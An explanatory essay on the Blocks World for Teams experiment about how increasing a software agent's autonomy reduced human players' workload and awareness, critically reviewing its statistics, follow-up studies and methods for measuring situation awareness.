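# The trade-off between autonomy and opacity in human-agent teams

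## What do autonomy and opacity mean in a team of people and agents?

Blocks World for Teams is a computer game in which a person and a software agent fetch coloured blocks from nine rooms and drop them off in a set order. The agent is a program that moves its own figure around the map and takes commands from the person. Neither player can see the other, and each sees only the blocks in the room it is in. If the next block due is red and both players go to find one, one of them makes a wasted trip, and the person may not find out until the agent reports that it has finished.

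Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, used this game to test a claim about teams of people and machines. When an agent has more autonomy, it decides and does more without human direction, so the person's burden of directing and managing it falls. But the person also finds it harder to keep track of what the agent is doing and to predict what it will do next. They called this difficulty opacity, and they expected that at some point it would cancel out the team's gains from the lighter burden. This conflicted with a common assumption, found in the US Department of Defense roadmap they quote, that greater autonomy makes unmanned systems perform better.

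The claim is conditional. Johnson and colleagues expected opacity to grow when designers build in no support for coordination, and they deliberately left nearly all such support out of their agent, which reported to the person only when a task was complete. So they did not claim that autonomy necessarily makes an agent hard to follow. If autonomy does so by itself, the remedy is less autonomy, but if it does so only in agents that act without informing anyone, the remedy is better communication.

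### What counts as more autonomy

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) divides autonomy into self-sufficiency and self-directedness. An agent can have one without the other. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a task without help, as when a Roomba vacuums a room. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control. The Mars rover had little of this freedom because NASA's engineers controlled it tightly.

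A machine may be able to work out the options, pick one, carry it out and report the result, but take each step only when a person asks. It is fully self-sufficient because it can do all of the work, but it has no self-directedness. The opposite case is an agent with full authority over a task that it does badly. A diagram in the 2012 article names each combination. An agent that is low in both self-sufficiency and self-directedness is a burden, because somebody has to manage everything it does. A competent agent with little freedom is underused, and an incompetent agent with a lot of freedom is over-trusted. Opacity is the name for the remaining combination, in which the agent is both competent and free.

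That placement separates opacity from poor performance. Johnson and colleagues programmed their agent never to make a mistake, so any trouble the team had could not come from people trusting a faulty agent.

Engineers have more often put autonomy on a single scale. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles. The condensed version that most people cite has ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 7 it acts and must then inform the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if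 it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

From level 7 of this scale upwards, the computer already acts on its own, and levels 7 to 9 differ in how much the person hears about it. A designer who moves up these levels to increase autonomy therefore also reduces the information the person receives. Comparing an agent at level 10 with one at level 5 could not show whether any harm came from the added autonomy or the lost information. This matters for the 2012 experiment, because Johnson and colleagues used the levels to help rank their agents and described the most autonomous one in the words of level 10.

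The scale has other weaknesses, several of which the same group had already listed in the 2011 essay. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their table for a single elementary decision, and later authors stretched it to cover whole teams doing complex work. It is also not always clear which of two levels is more autonomous. A machine that gathers options has already made much of the choice if it filters them and the person has no other way to learn of them, even though it looks less autonomous than a machine that chooses. Autonomy is also relative to a task, so almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. The driverless cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race run by the US military's research agency, were built to drive a given course unaided, but that does not mean they could go out and buy groceries.

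These are good objections, but they do not rule out every comparison. If two agents do the same task, and one makes every decision the other makes plus one more, it seems fair to call that agent more autonomous.

Neglect tolerance, which Daniel Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed in 2003, is based on how long a person can ignore a robot on a given task before the robot becomes unproductive. In the blocks game, an agent that understands only "go to that room" arrives and then stands still. An agent that understands "find a red block" can search room after room before it needs another command. If the person can tell the agent to achieve the goal, it needs no further attention, and its neglect tolerance is infinite. The measure covers what the agent needs from the person but not what the person needs from the agent, so a person may still need to watch an agent that never requires attention.

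### Opacity in a teammate and opacity in a model

*The fundamental principle of coactive design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) defines opacity as the inability of team members "to maintain sufficient awareness of the state and actions of others", where "sufficient" means enough for the team to perform effectively. The 2012 article repeats this definition.

Under this definition, an agent is opaque only to a particular teammate during a particular task. In the blocks game, an observer who could see the whole map from above would easily follow the agent that is opaque to its partner. How much awareness a teammate needs depends on the task. The definition also covers what the agent knows about the person, since "others" includes people, so an agent that isn't told what its human partner is carrying is badly informed too.

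In writing about machine learning, "opacity" usually means something else. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call a system opaque when there is no reliable way to see how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. Following the sociologist Jenna Burrell, they note that opacity can depend on the user as well as the machine. A system can be opaque in practice, because the user lacks the training to understand it or because nobody has time to inspect all its connections and weights. It can also be opaque in principle, so that not even the developer could understand it. They consider large neural networks generally opaque in both ways, and symbolic systems, which run on explicit rules, generally transparent.

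By that standard, the agent in the blocks game is very transparent. When it has to search, it goes to the nearest room it has not yet searched. Johnson and colleagues chose this rule because it was the most common approach among human players, and they thought people would find it easy to understand and predict. Yet a player who knows the rule could still have no idea where the agent is two minutes into the game, because that depends on which rooms it has visited and what it found there, and the player has seen none of this.

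The reverse also happens. When a neural network reads handwritten postcodes on a mail-sorting line, nobody can usefully explain how its weights turn ink into digits, but the worker beside the belt knows what the machine will do with the next envelope.

The two kinds of opacity affect each other. Wood and Rebera point out that people predict an opaque model's behaviour less reliably, and a teammate who cannot predict what a model will do is more likely to lose track of what it is doing. In their example, a model that security services use to flag possible threats wrongly flags an unarmed man. A human operator looks at the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. If the same model is part of a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, there may be nobody able to stop the mistake. The model is equally hard to interpret in both cases, but the weapon acts on the output without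 a person seeing it first.

Drivers of semi-autonomous cars are an in-between case because they watch the car move from inside it. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) reports that these drivers build working theories of the car, often in human terms, saying that it "sees", "hesitates" or becomes "overwhelmed". They cannot check whether these theories are right. The problem is most apparent at complex intersections, in bad weather and on rural roads, where a driver can see what the car is doing but may have no solid basis for predicting what it will do next.

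### Why dependence makes awareness matter

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage the dependencies in their joint activity. Some dependencies are hard, meaning that the work cannot go ahead without them. In the blocks game, a blue block due second cannot count until someone has delivered the red block due first. Other dependencies are soft, meaning that the work could go ahead but goes better if one party helps. For example, a player might mention that there are two yellow blocks in the far corner room, or a colleague might call to say that she is running late.

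Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions about the joint work that teammates share and know they share. The idea comes from the linguistics of conversation, where Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan argued in 1991 that all collective action depends on it. Teammates cannot realistically share everything they know, and Johnson and colleagues propose that the interdependence between teammates determines what is relevant. The blocks players need to agree on which colour comes next and who is getting it, but they do not need a record of each other's every step.

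Situation awareness is a term from aviation and human-factors research for an individual's grasp of what is going on. Mica Endsley's widely used model divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next. At the first level, a player knows that the agent has just picked up a red block. At the second, the player realises that red is taken care of and it is time to look for blue. At the third, the player expects the agent to reach the drop zone soon. Opacity can occur at any of these levels, and a person who perceives what is happening may still fail to predict what comes next, as some of the drivers did.

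Awareness matters much less when one party hands over a whole task. Someone who leaves a robot vacuum running in an empty flat needs to know almost nothing about its progress, and not knowing does no harm if the floor is clean by evening. The most autonomous agent in the blocks game could have delivered every block by itself, and its opacity would have been harmless if the person had left it to do so. Its opacity was a problem because the person was fetching blocks too, and had to decide which colour to look for, whether to deliver a block now or hold it, and whether to wait at a doorway. The right choice depended on what the agent was doing at that moment.

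Even after handing a task over to a machine completely, people occasionally need to know what it is doing, because machines fail and somebody may have to step in. When people and agents depend on each other, they need that awareness at nearly every step.

In an early paper, *Coactive Design: Why Interdependence Must Shape Autonomy*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues point out that wherever one party depends on another for a resource or for timing, it also has to keep track of what it is waiting for. They call this a monitoring dependency. The dependent party can either watch or wait for a signal, as a person waiting for a lift can look at the doors or listen for the bell. If it can't watch, it relies entirely on the signal, so the other party has to send one.

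A pilot study in the same paper suggests how people handle this when they are free to talk. Twelve people played the blocks game in all-human teams of two to eight. Roughly 60 per cent of their communication was updates about their own progress or where things were, although they could have finished the task without any. As the required order of the blocks became more complicated, progress updates came to dominate, and talk about who should do what became less prominent. Johnson and colleagues say this is too early to be conclusive, and twelve players can provide only a hint, but it fits the argument because the players spent more of their talk on saying how far they had got when they depended more on each other's timing. The software agent that replaced the human partner in 2012 sent only one kind of update, a notice that a task was complete.

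## What did the Blocks World for Teams experiment find?

People who played the blocks game with a more autonomous agent found it less demanding to work with but felt less aware of what it was doing. The 2012 experiment supports both findings well. Johnson and colleagues also wanted to show that this loss of awareness eventually makes the team perform worse, but their evidence for that is much weaker.

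The researchers had predicted that team performance would peak before the agent reached full autonomy, because opacity would cancel out the gains from the lighter burden. They called this peak an inflection point, although in mathematics the term means a change of curvature.

To test the prediction, Johnson and colleagues recruited 24 students at Delft University of Technology, 17 men and 7 women aged 19 to 39, and trained them until they could handle a simplified version of the task. Each student then played one game with each of four versions of the agent, called treatments, for a total of 96 games.

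Johnson and colleagues wanted to study burden and opacity, so they designed the experiment to rule out two other problems, over-trust and underuse. The agent played without errors, which ruled out over-trust. To rule out underuse, where a person steers a capable agent step by step, they gave players only the highest-level commands that each version of the agent could handle. As a result, players lost a means of steering each time the agent gained autonomy.

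### One block under four treatments

Suppose a red block is due next and the player wants the agent to fetch it. In treatment 1, the player picks a room, tells the agent to go there and tells it to enter. If the room has no red block, the player picks another room and gives both commands again. Once the agent is in the right room, the player tells it to go to the block, pick it up, go to the drop zone, enter and put the block down. The player is in effect controlling two figures at once.

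Treatment 2 combines some of these steps. One command sends the agent to a room and through the door, and another has it take the red block to the drop zone. The player still chooses the colour and the room, so the agent makes no additional decisions.

In treatment 3 the player can tell the agent to find a red block. The agent searches room after room until it finds one, then reports this and waits for the player's next instruction. The agent now decides where to look, but the player still decides which colour it looks for and whether it searches or delivers.

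In treatment 4 the player gives a single command, to achieve the goal. The agent decides for itself to look for a red block, finds one, delivers it and moves on to another colour. It never tells the player that it has chosen red.

*RT4T*, a 2015 workshop paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues that retells the experiment, points out that once the agent chooses its own rooms, the player no longer knows which room the agent has chosen, and the agent chooses without knowing what the player knows. For example, a player who has just found a room empty would never send the agent there, but an agent choosing for itself may go and look anyway.

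In every treatment the agent reported only completed tasks, but the assigned tasks got bigger from one treatment to the next, so the agent sent fewer reports. An agent assigned to find a red block told the player as soon as it had found one, but an agent assigned the whole game reported nothing until the game was over.

Even then, players probably had some information about what the agent was doing. *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) describes a version of the game in which a bar below the drop zone shows everyone which blocks the team has to deliver, so each player can tell when the other has delivered one. If the 2012 players had the same bar, they could follow the agent's deliveries. They still couldn't see which room it was searching or what it was carrying, which they needed to know to stay out of its way.

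### Burden and awareness both fell

After the last game, the players ranked the four treatments by how demanding the agent was to work with and by how aware they had felt of its current and future actions. Johnson and colleagues analysed both rankings with the Friedman test, which checks whether people's rankings agree more than chance would explain. The statistic was 34.225 for burden and 49.700 for awareness, both above the 7.815 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level with four treatments. If all 24 players had given identical rankings, it would have been 72.

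These are strong results. Players found the agent less demanding as its autonomy increased, and they felt less aware of what it was doing.

Players also gave fewer commands. Johnson and colleagues treat this as a second, independent measure of burden, but the drop is partly a result of the experiment's design, since a player who can ask for red with one command needs fewer commands.

Johnson and colleagues report only one test, covering all four treatments together, so it doesn't show between which treatments awareness fell. A separate test of treatments 1 and 2 would have been useful. According to the 2015 paper, going from treatment 1 to treatment 2 should have reduced the burden without adding any opacity, because the player still made every decision. If awareness fell even there, something other than the agent's own decisions must have been responsible.

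### Did the team perform worse?

As predicted, average completion times improved as autonomy increased, then got worse. But the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). If autonomy had no effect on speed, differences at least this large would turn up about one time in five.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the task was too variable to show the effect, which is reasonable. Completion time varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a typical penalty for poor coordination was about 30 seconds of redundant activity. If the 160 seconds is a standard deviation, then with 24 players the average difference between two treatments has a standard error of about 46 seconds and would have to be around 90 seconds to reach significance. An experiment of this size could easily miss a 30-second penalty, but the completion times are also no evidence that the penalty exists.

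They also note that for 83 per cent of the participants, the highest level of autonomy (treatment 4) did not give the fastest time. This is weak evidence for the turning point, because if all four treatments were equally fast, treatment 4 would still fail to come first for 75 per cent of people. The 83 per cent is 20 people out of 24, where chance alone predicts 18, and chance would produce 20 or more about a quarter of the time. The prediction itself has the same weakness, since predicting that one particular treatment out of four will not come out best would be right three times in four even if the treatments made no difference.

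The agent spent much less time standing still as its autonomy increased, because it spent less time waiting for commands. The players' own idle time fell only slightly, perhaps because they could give commands while their figures were moving. The two players together still entered about the same number of rooms and delivered about the same number of blocks in every treatment. Johnson and colleagues conclude that keeping the agent busy does not improve performance, which seems right for this game.

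### Duplicated work, blocked doorways and lost boxes

The best evidence of poor coordination is the time both players spent carrying blocks of the same colour at the same time. No colour appeared twice in the required sequence, so one of the two blocks was always useless. This duplication happened almost only in treatment 4.

Johnson and colleagues call this duplication a side effect of opacity, but they also say it was no surprise, because only in treatment 4 could the agent choose which block to pick up. In the other treatments the player chose for both, and a player carrying a red block is unlikely to send the agent for another red one. When two players choose separately and neither tells the other what they have chosen, they will sometimes choose the same thing.

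The agent's ignorance contributed to the duplicated work as much as the player's did, since either could have gone for blue if they had known the other had red. The awareness ranking covers only what the player knew. The duplicated work therefore shows that there was a problem with how information flowed in the team, but not that the problem was the player's poor awareness of the agent.

The agent also blocked the player from entering a room far more often in treatment 4 than in any other treatment. Only one player can be in a room at a time, so the other has to wait outside or go elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues describe the difference as significant but give no test result for it. They admit that the measure is indirect, since waiting at the door is sometimes the quickest option.

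Collisions at doorways increased sharply only in treatment 4, even though the agent had already been choosing its own rooms in treatment 3 without telling the player. Not knowing which room the agent will enter therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause so many collisions. One possible explanation is that in treatment 3 the player could send the agent after a different colour, which would tend to keep the two apart, whereas in treatment 4 they were often after the same one.

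The remaining measure of error is the number of boxes lost, meaning dropped in the hallway or put in the drop zone out of order. Teams lost ten in the whole experiment, including five in treatment 4 and three in treatment 1. The agent made no errors, so the players must have lost them. Johnson and colleagues attribute the three in treatment 1 to the high workload. Treatment 4 had the lowest workload, so they attribute those five to opacity.

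Ten lost boxes in 96 games are far too few to support this. If the treatments made no difference and each loss was independent, treatment 4 would still have five or more of the ten about 8 per cent of the time. The losses may not have been independent, since one careless player could have lost several. Some of the boxes may also have been surplus. A player still holding a red box after the agent has delivered one no longer needs it and may drop it in the hallway, in which case the count of lost boxes would partly repeat the count of duplicated work.

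### What the players preferred

The players' opinions fit the predicted turning point better than their completion times do. When Johnson and colleagues asked which team had performed best, 63 per cent (15 people) chose treatment 3 and 17 per cent (4 people) chose treatment 4. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven among those 19 people only around 2 per cent of the time.

Players also ranked the agents by how much they would like to play with them again. Treatment 3 ranked highest, and the Friedman statistic was 22.150, well above the threshold. So both players' ratings of how well the team was doing and their preference for an agent as a partner do seem to have peaked. The completion times don't show whether the team with that agent actually did better.

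Players who ranked treatment 3 highly gave reasons that included "shared information", "ability to anticipate" and "predictable". Johnson and colleagues take these reasons as support for their claim about opacity. The reasons are also the experiment's most direct evidence that players cared about being able to follow the agent.

Some of the other answers are harder to explain. One was "low burden", although treatment 4 required fewer commands and the players had ranked it as less demanding. Johnson and colleagues suggest that there may be kinds of burden other than giving commands. Wondering where your partner is could be one. Another answer was "cleverest", although the agent in treatment 4 could do everything this one could and more. So a more independent agent doesn't necessarily seem cleverer to people.

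Another answer was "automatic, but still have control". Johnson and colleagues suspect that people liked treatment 3 because the player holds the overall plan and most of the context. They conclude that "transparency and control may be more important than autonomy". But players lost both transparency and control in treatment 4. A player might dislike that treatment because they couldn't tell what the agent was doing, because they couldn't do anything about it, or because the agent was playing the interesting part of the game, and a preference ranking doesn't show which.

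### The agent got quieter as it got freer

The experiment shows that when a silent agent makes more of the decisions, its human teammate feels less aware of what it is doing. It doesn't show that the same would happen with an agent that talked.

In treatment 1 the player knows where the agent is going because the player has just sent it there. Each decision handed to the agent removes knowledge that the player used to get by making that decision, and nothing in the experiment replaced it. The agent also had fewer completed tasks to report. Autonomy went up while information went down, as on the upper levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so we can't tell from the results which of the two made people feel less aware.

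Separating the effects of autonomy and silence would require a fifth treatment, with an agent as autonomous as the one in treatment 4 that also announces what it is doing, for example that it is going to get a red block or has found a blue one in the corner room. If players felt as aware of this agent as of the one in treatment 3, silence would explain their lower awareness in treatment 4. If they still felt less aware, there would be some reason to think that autonomy itself makes an agent harder to follow.

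Johnson and colleagues admit that leaving out such announcements may look extreme in a game where the need to coordinate is so obvious, but they point out that many real systems are just as opaque. That is a fair reason to run the experiment, and the conclusion of their 2012 article is consistent with it. There they describe a "limited evaluation" and attribute the opacity to autonomy that increased without any provision for the players' interdependence.

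Johnson and colleagues make stronger claims in their 2015 paper. They write that autonomy improved performance up to a point and then made it worse, and they list completion time among the measures that showed this, although they report the same p-value of 0.20 a few pages earlier. They also say that the loss of common ground and situation awareness caused the errors. Neither account reports whether the players who felt least aware made the most errors, which would be the obvious check. Opacity plausibly led to the errors, but the experiment didn't establish that it did.

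### Has anyone repeated it?

The experiment appears to have no published replication, though repeating it would not be very expensive. *RT4T* describes a newer three-dimensional testbed built to succeed the blocks game, but the original is still available. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), a technical report that compares testbeds, lists it as open-source software that can record basic performance data. Several researchers have used it since 2012, but to study other questions.

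Harbers and colleagues came closest to testing an agent that communicates more, by having agents in the blocks game explain their behaviour to their human teammates. The explanations improved the players' experience but did not always improve the team's performance. This is some evidence that telling people more is not enough to make a team work well, although the study did not compare levels of autonomy.

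The awareness ranking did not cover what the agent knows about the person. Van der Kruk, Jorge and colleagues (2021) addressed this gap in *The Influence of Information Sharing on the Predictability of the Human*, using the game to study what a person should share so that an agent can anticipate the person's actions.

For his master's thesis at Delft, *The performance Impact of Communication Failure in BlocksWorld for Teams*, van den Oever ran teams made up only of software agents and deleted some of their messages. The teams did better than a single agent when every message arrived, but they slowed down when messages were lost, and some of them did worse than the single agent. The agents made their own decisions throughout, so the slowdown came from the lost messages, not from an increase in autonomy. At least for performance, this fits the idea that a lack of communication caused much of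 the harm in the 2012 experiment. A test without people can't show how aware a person would feel.

The closest thing to a new test with human players used a different game. In *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues, 2024), 50 people sorted deliveries in a simulated office with an agent. The agent's autonomy was either fixed at one of four levels or changed with the situation, and each person worked with only one version for three eight-minute rounds. Some of the work required both partners, since only the person could pick up documents and only the agent could pick up the labels for them.

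As in the blocks game, people gave fewer commands to the more autonomous agents, with an average of 30 for no autonomy and 16 for high autonomy. But there was no sign of a turning point. Among the fixed levels, the team's average score was highest with high autonomy, at 210.9 points against 206 with none, and the agent that adjusted its autonomy averaged 220. None of these differences was significant, but with ten people in each condition, only a large effect would have been significant.

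This agent differed from the silent one in the blocks game. People could see it working whenever it was in their field of view. The highly autonomous version was also designed to tell the person when it switched tasks, but according to the results section it sent messages only to get the person to do something differently, so it isn't clear how much people heard from it. It also made mistakes, sometimes bringing a label of the wrong colour.

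Salikutluk and colleagues did not ask people how aware they had felt of the agent's actions, so the study can't confirm or contradict the main finding from 2012. They did ask people to watch replays of their games and rate how well the agent had communicated what it was doing. The highly autonomous agent scored 3.8 out of 5, and the agent with no autonomy, which sent no messages, scored 1.8. One participant still wanted the agents that brought labels to say which label they were going to bring before they set off, so that the participant could decide which document to work on next.

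## How is awareness of an agent's actions measured, and what can a ranking show?

The finding that players felt less aware of a more autonomous agent comes from a single survey question. After the last of the four games, Johnson and colleagues asked each player to rank the treatments by how aware they had felt of the agent's current and future actions, from 1 (most aware) to 4 (least aware). The researchers did not stop any game to ask players where the agent was, so the experiment has no direct record of what players knew.

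### What a ranking gains and what it loses

Johnson and colleagues had players rank the four treatments by their awareness in each, rather than score each one out of ten. People use rating scales differently, so one player's 5 may mean the same as another's 8. A ranking avoids this problem because each player compares only their own four games. Players also have to choose between treatments that some of them might otherwise have scored equally.

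Differences between people can easily be larger than differences between agents. In a bachelor's project at Delft, *Influence of shared information on predictability in human-agent teams*, Nagy, Verhagen and colleagues (2021) had 27 people play a version of the blocks game. Each person played with one of four agents, which shared different kinds of information, and rated its predictability on a five-point scale. The three people who had worked with the game before gave an average of 4.4, and the eight with no background in computer science gave 3.8. The averages for the four agents were all between 3.8 and 4.2. Three people are too few to prove much, but differences between people are a concern when an experimenter compares their ratings instead of collecting rankings.

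However, a ranking does not show how much awareness differed between treatments. A player who felt 90, 85, 80 and 75 per cent aware in the four treatments gives the same ranking as one who felt 90, 60, 30 and 5 per cent aware.

The ranking also contains no absolute levels of awareness, which is a bigger problem here because opacity is a lack of sufficient awareness. Players had to put one treatment first and another last even if they knew enough in every game or were lost in every game. So the ranking shows that players felt less aware as autonomy increased, but it can't show that they ever felt less aware than they needed to be.

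The question also combined the present and the future. Johnson and colleagues (2015) write that they expected players to have more trouble both understanding what was happening and anticipating the agent, but a player can have one problem without the other. A player in treatment 4 who knows the agent's search rule may not know where the agent is, but could predict its next move if told its location. That player had to combine a good answer and a bad one into a single rank, and we can't tell which counted for more.

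Players also answered from memory. Games lasted ten to fifteen minutes on average, so a player who filled in the survey after the fourth game had to recall the first one from about half an hour earlier or more. Relying on memory probably made the rankings less precise, though a randomised order of treatments should stop it from favouring any one of them.

The treatments also differed very visibly in how much the player steered the agent, which is harder to deal with. A player who couldn't remember how aware they had felt might have assumed they had known more in the games where they gave all the orders. The ranking would then partly measure control rather than awareness.

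### What the Friedman test can and can't detect

The Friedman test starts from each treatment's rank sum, which is the total of the ranks that all 24 players gave it. A treatment that everybody ranked first would have a rank sum of 24, and one that everybody ranked last would have 96. If the treatments made no difference to the rankings, each sum would be near 60.

The test statistic measures how far the sums are from being equal. For n people who rank k treatments, with rank sums R₁ to Rₖ, it is:

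12 / (nk(k + 1)) × (R₁² + R₂² + … + Rₖ²) − 3n(k + 1)

With n = 24 and k = 4, the first part is 12/480, or 1/40, and the last part is 360. So the calculation squares the four rank sums, adds the squares, divides the total by 40 and subtracts 360.

Johnson and colleagues show the average rank of each treatment in a bar chart but don't report the rank sums. The two sets below are invented to show what the statistic leaves out.

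| Treatment | Invented set A | Invented set B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 31 |
| 2 | 57 | 53 |
| 3 | 67 | 63 |
| 4 | 89 | 93 |

The squares in each set add up to 16,388. Dividing by 40 gives 409.7, and subtracting 360 gives 49.7, the figure Johnson and colleagues report for awareness.

But in set A the largest step, 30 points, comes between treatments 1 and 2, before the agent makes any decisions of its own. In set B it comes between treatments 3 and 4, when the agent starts choosing its own colours. Only set B would fit the idea that players lose track of an agent because it decides things for itself. The Friedman statistic is the same for both sets because it depends only on how spread out the four sums are.

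Follow-up tests on pairs of treatments are needed to find where awareness fell. Four treatments make six pairs, and testing each at the 5 per cent level could raise the chance of at least one false positive to as much as 30 per cent, so these tests use a stricter threshold. The Nemenyi test, a common choice, would require two rank sums to differ by about 23 points in an experiment of this size. Between neighbouring treatments, only the change from treatment 1 to treatment 2 is large enough in set A, and only the change from treatment 3 to treatment 4 in set B.

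A simpler follow-up would be to count how many of the 24 players ranked treatment 1 above treatment 2 for awareness. If the two were equal, the count should be about 12. After correcting for six comparisons, the difference would be significant only if at least 19 players agreed on which treatment ranked higher. Johnson and colleagues had the data for this, and it would have been more informative than the overall test.

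The formula gives the published burden figure, 34.225, for 24 players only if the squared rank sums add up to 15,769, an odd number. If no player gives two treatments the same rank, the rank sums are four whole numbers that add up to 240, and the squares of such numbers always add up to an even number. So either some players tied treatments on burden or there is a misprint. This makes little difference to the result, and the awareness figure doesn't have the same problem.

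### How strongly the players agreed

The Friedman statistic grows with the number of players, so it is a poor guide to how strongly they agreed. Kendall's W corrects for this by dividing the statistic by its maximum possible value.

If all 24 players had given the same ranking, the rank sums would be 24, 48, 72 and 96. Their squares add up to 17,280, so the Friedman statistic would be 17,280/40 − 360 = 72. This is its maximum, which in general is n(k − 1), here 24 × 3. W is the Friedman statistic divided by this maximum, so it runs from 0, when all the rank sums are equal, to 1, when everybody gives the same ranking.

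W is 0.69 (49.7/72) for awareness, 0.48 for burden, and 0.31 for preference, meaning which agent players would like to play with again. If we correlated the rankings of every possible pair of players, the average correlation would be about 0.68 for awareness, 0.45 for burden, and 0.28 for preference.

Players therefore agreed more about awareness than about anything else Johnson and colleagues had them rank. It makes sense that preferences varied more, since people want different things from a partner. The lower agreement about burden is more surprising, because the number of commands players had to give clearly fell. This difference in agreement is some evidence that players didn't simply reverse their burden ranking when they ranked awareness.

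But W measures how much people agree on the order, not how large the differences are. If 24 people lift four bags and rank them by weight, they may all give the same ranking whether the bags differ by half a kilogram or by five. A W of 0.69 could therefore reflect a small loss of awareness that most players noticed.

### Felt awareness and tested awareness

A player who wrongly assumes that the agent is looking for a blue block may feel well informed until it arrives with a red one. Researchers who study situation awareness have therefore developed ways to test what people know, as well as asking how aware they feel. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, counts 38 measurement tools, which also include observer ratings and physiological measures such as eye tracking.

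The most common self-rating tool is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART. After a task, people rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much they could supply. The score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply. SART therefore partly measures workload, because a more demanding task lowers the score even if the person understands the situation just as well.

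The best-known test is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at unpredictable moments, hides the displays and asks questions about what is happening. In the blocks game, the experimenter could ask which colour the agent is carrying, whether the team still needs somebody to fetch blue, and which room the agent will enter next. These questions correspond to the three levels of Endsley's model: perceiving, understanding and projecting. The experimenter can check the answers against the game's record.

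The Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, leaves the task running. The experimenter asks one question at a time and records whether the answer is right and how long it takes. People can put off a question until they are less busy, and they can look at their displays before answering. Looking wouldn't help much in the blocks game, since the player's screen doesn't show the agent. A slow answer there would probably mean the player was trying to work out where the agent must be.

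Endsley compared SAGAT and SPAM in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021). *Measuring Situation Awareness* summarises her results: SAGAT detected a difference that researchers expected to find in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that followed the recommended procedure. The figure for SPAM was 64 per cent. Six of the 15 studies that checked found that SPAM, which asks a quick question, worsened performance or workload. None of the 11 that checked SAGAT found this, even though it freezes the task.

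That doesn't completely settle the worry about interruptions. Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in 1995 that the questions can change what people think about and remember. This seems quite likely in the blocks game, because a player who has been asked once which room the agent is in will probably start keeping track of it.

Endsley compared felt awareness with tested awareness in an earlier meta-analysis, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness* (2020). Most of the studies she collected found no significant correlation between SART and the tests, though some found moderate correlations. One study recorded both how accurate people's answers were and how confident they felt about them. People with higher SART scores tended to be more confident but less accurate.

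Endsley concludes that self-ratings of awareness mostly reflect confidence and workload. There is also evidence that people judge their awareness by how well things turned out, so those who succeed rate it higher even if they knew little.

This conclusion calls for caution because counting significant correlations is a poor way to measure the strength of a relationship, especially in small studies. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, made this criticism of the part of Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis on whether awareness scores predict performance. Endsley gave a paper full marks if at least one of its correlations was significant, and she averaged only the significant and nearly significant ones. For the 38 papers Bakdash and colleagues examined, the average correlation was 0.46 under her method and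 0.29 when they included all 241 correlations.

Some of their criticism also applies to the 2020 paper, although it wasn't aimed at that paper and nobody seems to have published a direct reply to it. The median study in their set had 24 participants, and they calculate that a study of that size would detect a true correlation of 0.29 only 41 per cent of the time. If the studies that compared SART with the tests were about as small, many would have found "no significant correlation" even where a modest one existed. Felt and tested awareness may therefore be more closely related than a count of significant results suggests, though they clearly aren't interchangeable.

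Endsley developed SAGAT and the model behind it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT as the best available tool, but notes that the evidence for its validity comes from her reviews. Her stake in SAGAT is less of a concern because those reviews cover more than 200 studies, many of them by other people.

Some of the problems with SART don't apply to the 2012 ranking, because Johnson and colleagues asked about awareness directly and didn't mix in questions about attention or demand. Most of the evidence against self-ratings also concerns whether people who give themselves high scores know more than others do. Someone can misjudge how their awareness compares with other people's and still be right that they knew more in one game than in another.

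Players also don't seem to have inferred their awareness from the team's success. Most thought the team did best in treatment 3, which was also their favourite, so that inference would probably have put treatment 3 near the top for awareness. Instead, players ranked their awareness lower as autonomy increased.

Players' confidence can still distort the ranking. In treatment 1, a player who has just sent the agent to a room can be confident that it's going there. In treatment 4, a player may feel unsure but still guess correctly most of the time, because the agent follows a simple rule. The ranking would then exaggerate how much knowledge the player had lost. A player who wrongly assumed they knew what the agent was doing would make the ranking understate the loss.

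### Asking people to predict the agent

The most direct way to measure awareness of an agent's actions is to have players predict what the agent will do next and compare their predictions with what it does. This is useful for studying teamwork because a player who can predict the agent's actions can plan their own around them.

Nagy and colleagues tried this in the blocks game. They paused the game and asked players which room the agent would go to, which block it would look for or pick up, or what it would do with the block it was carrying. They chose the pause points in advance, partly so that players couldn't find the answers in the agent's latest message.

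Players' average accuracy with the four agents ranged from 82 to 89 per cent, and the differences weren't significant. (The printed p-value of 1.31 is impossible, but the test statistic is clearly too small for significance.) Players could often predict the agent before it had told them anything, which suggests that the questions were too easy to show much difference between agents. A repeat of the 2012 experiment would do better with questions that players can't answer just by knowing the rules of the game.

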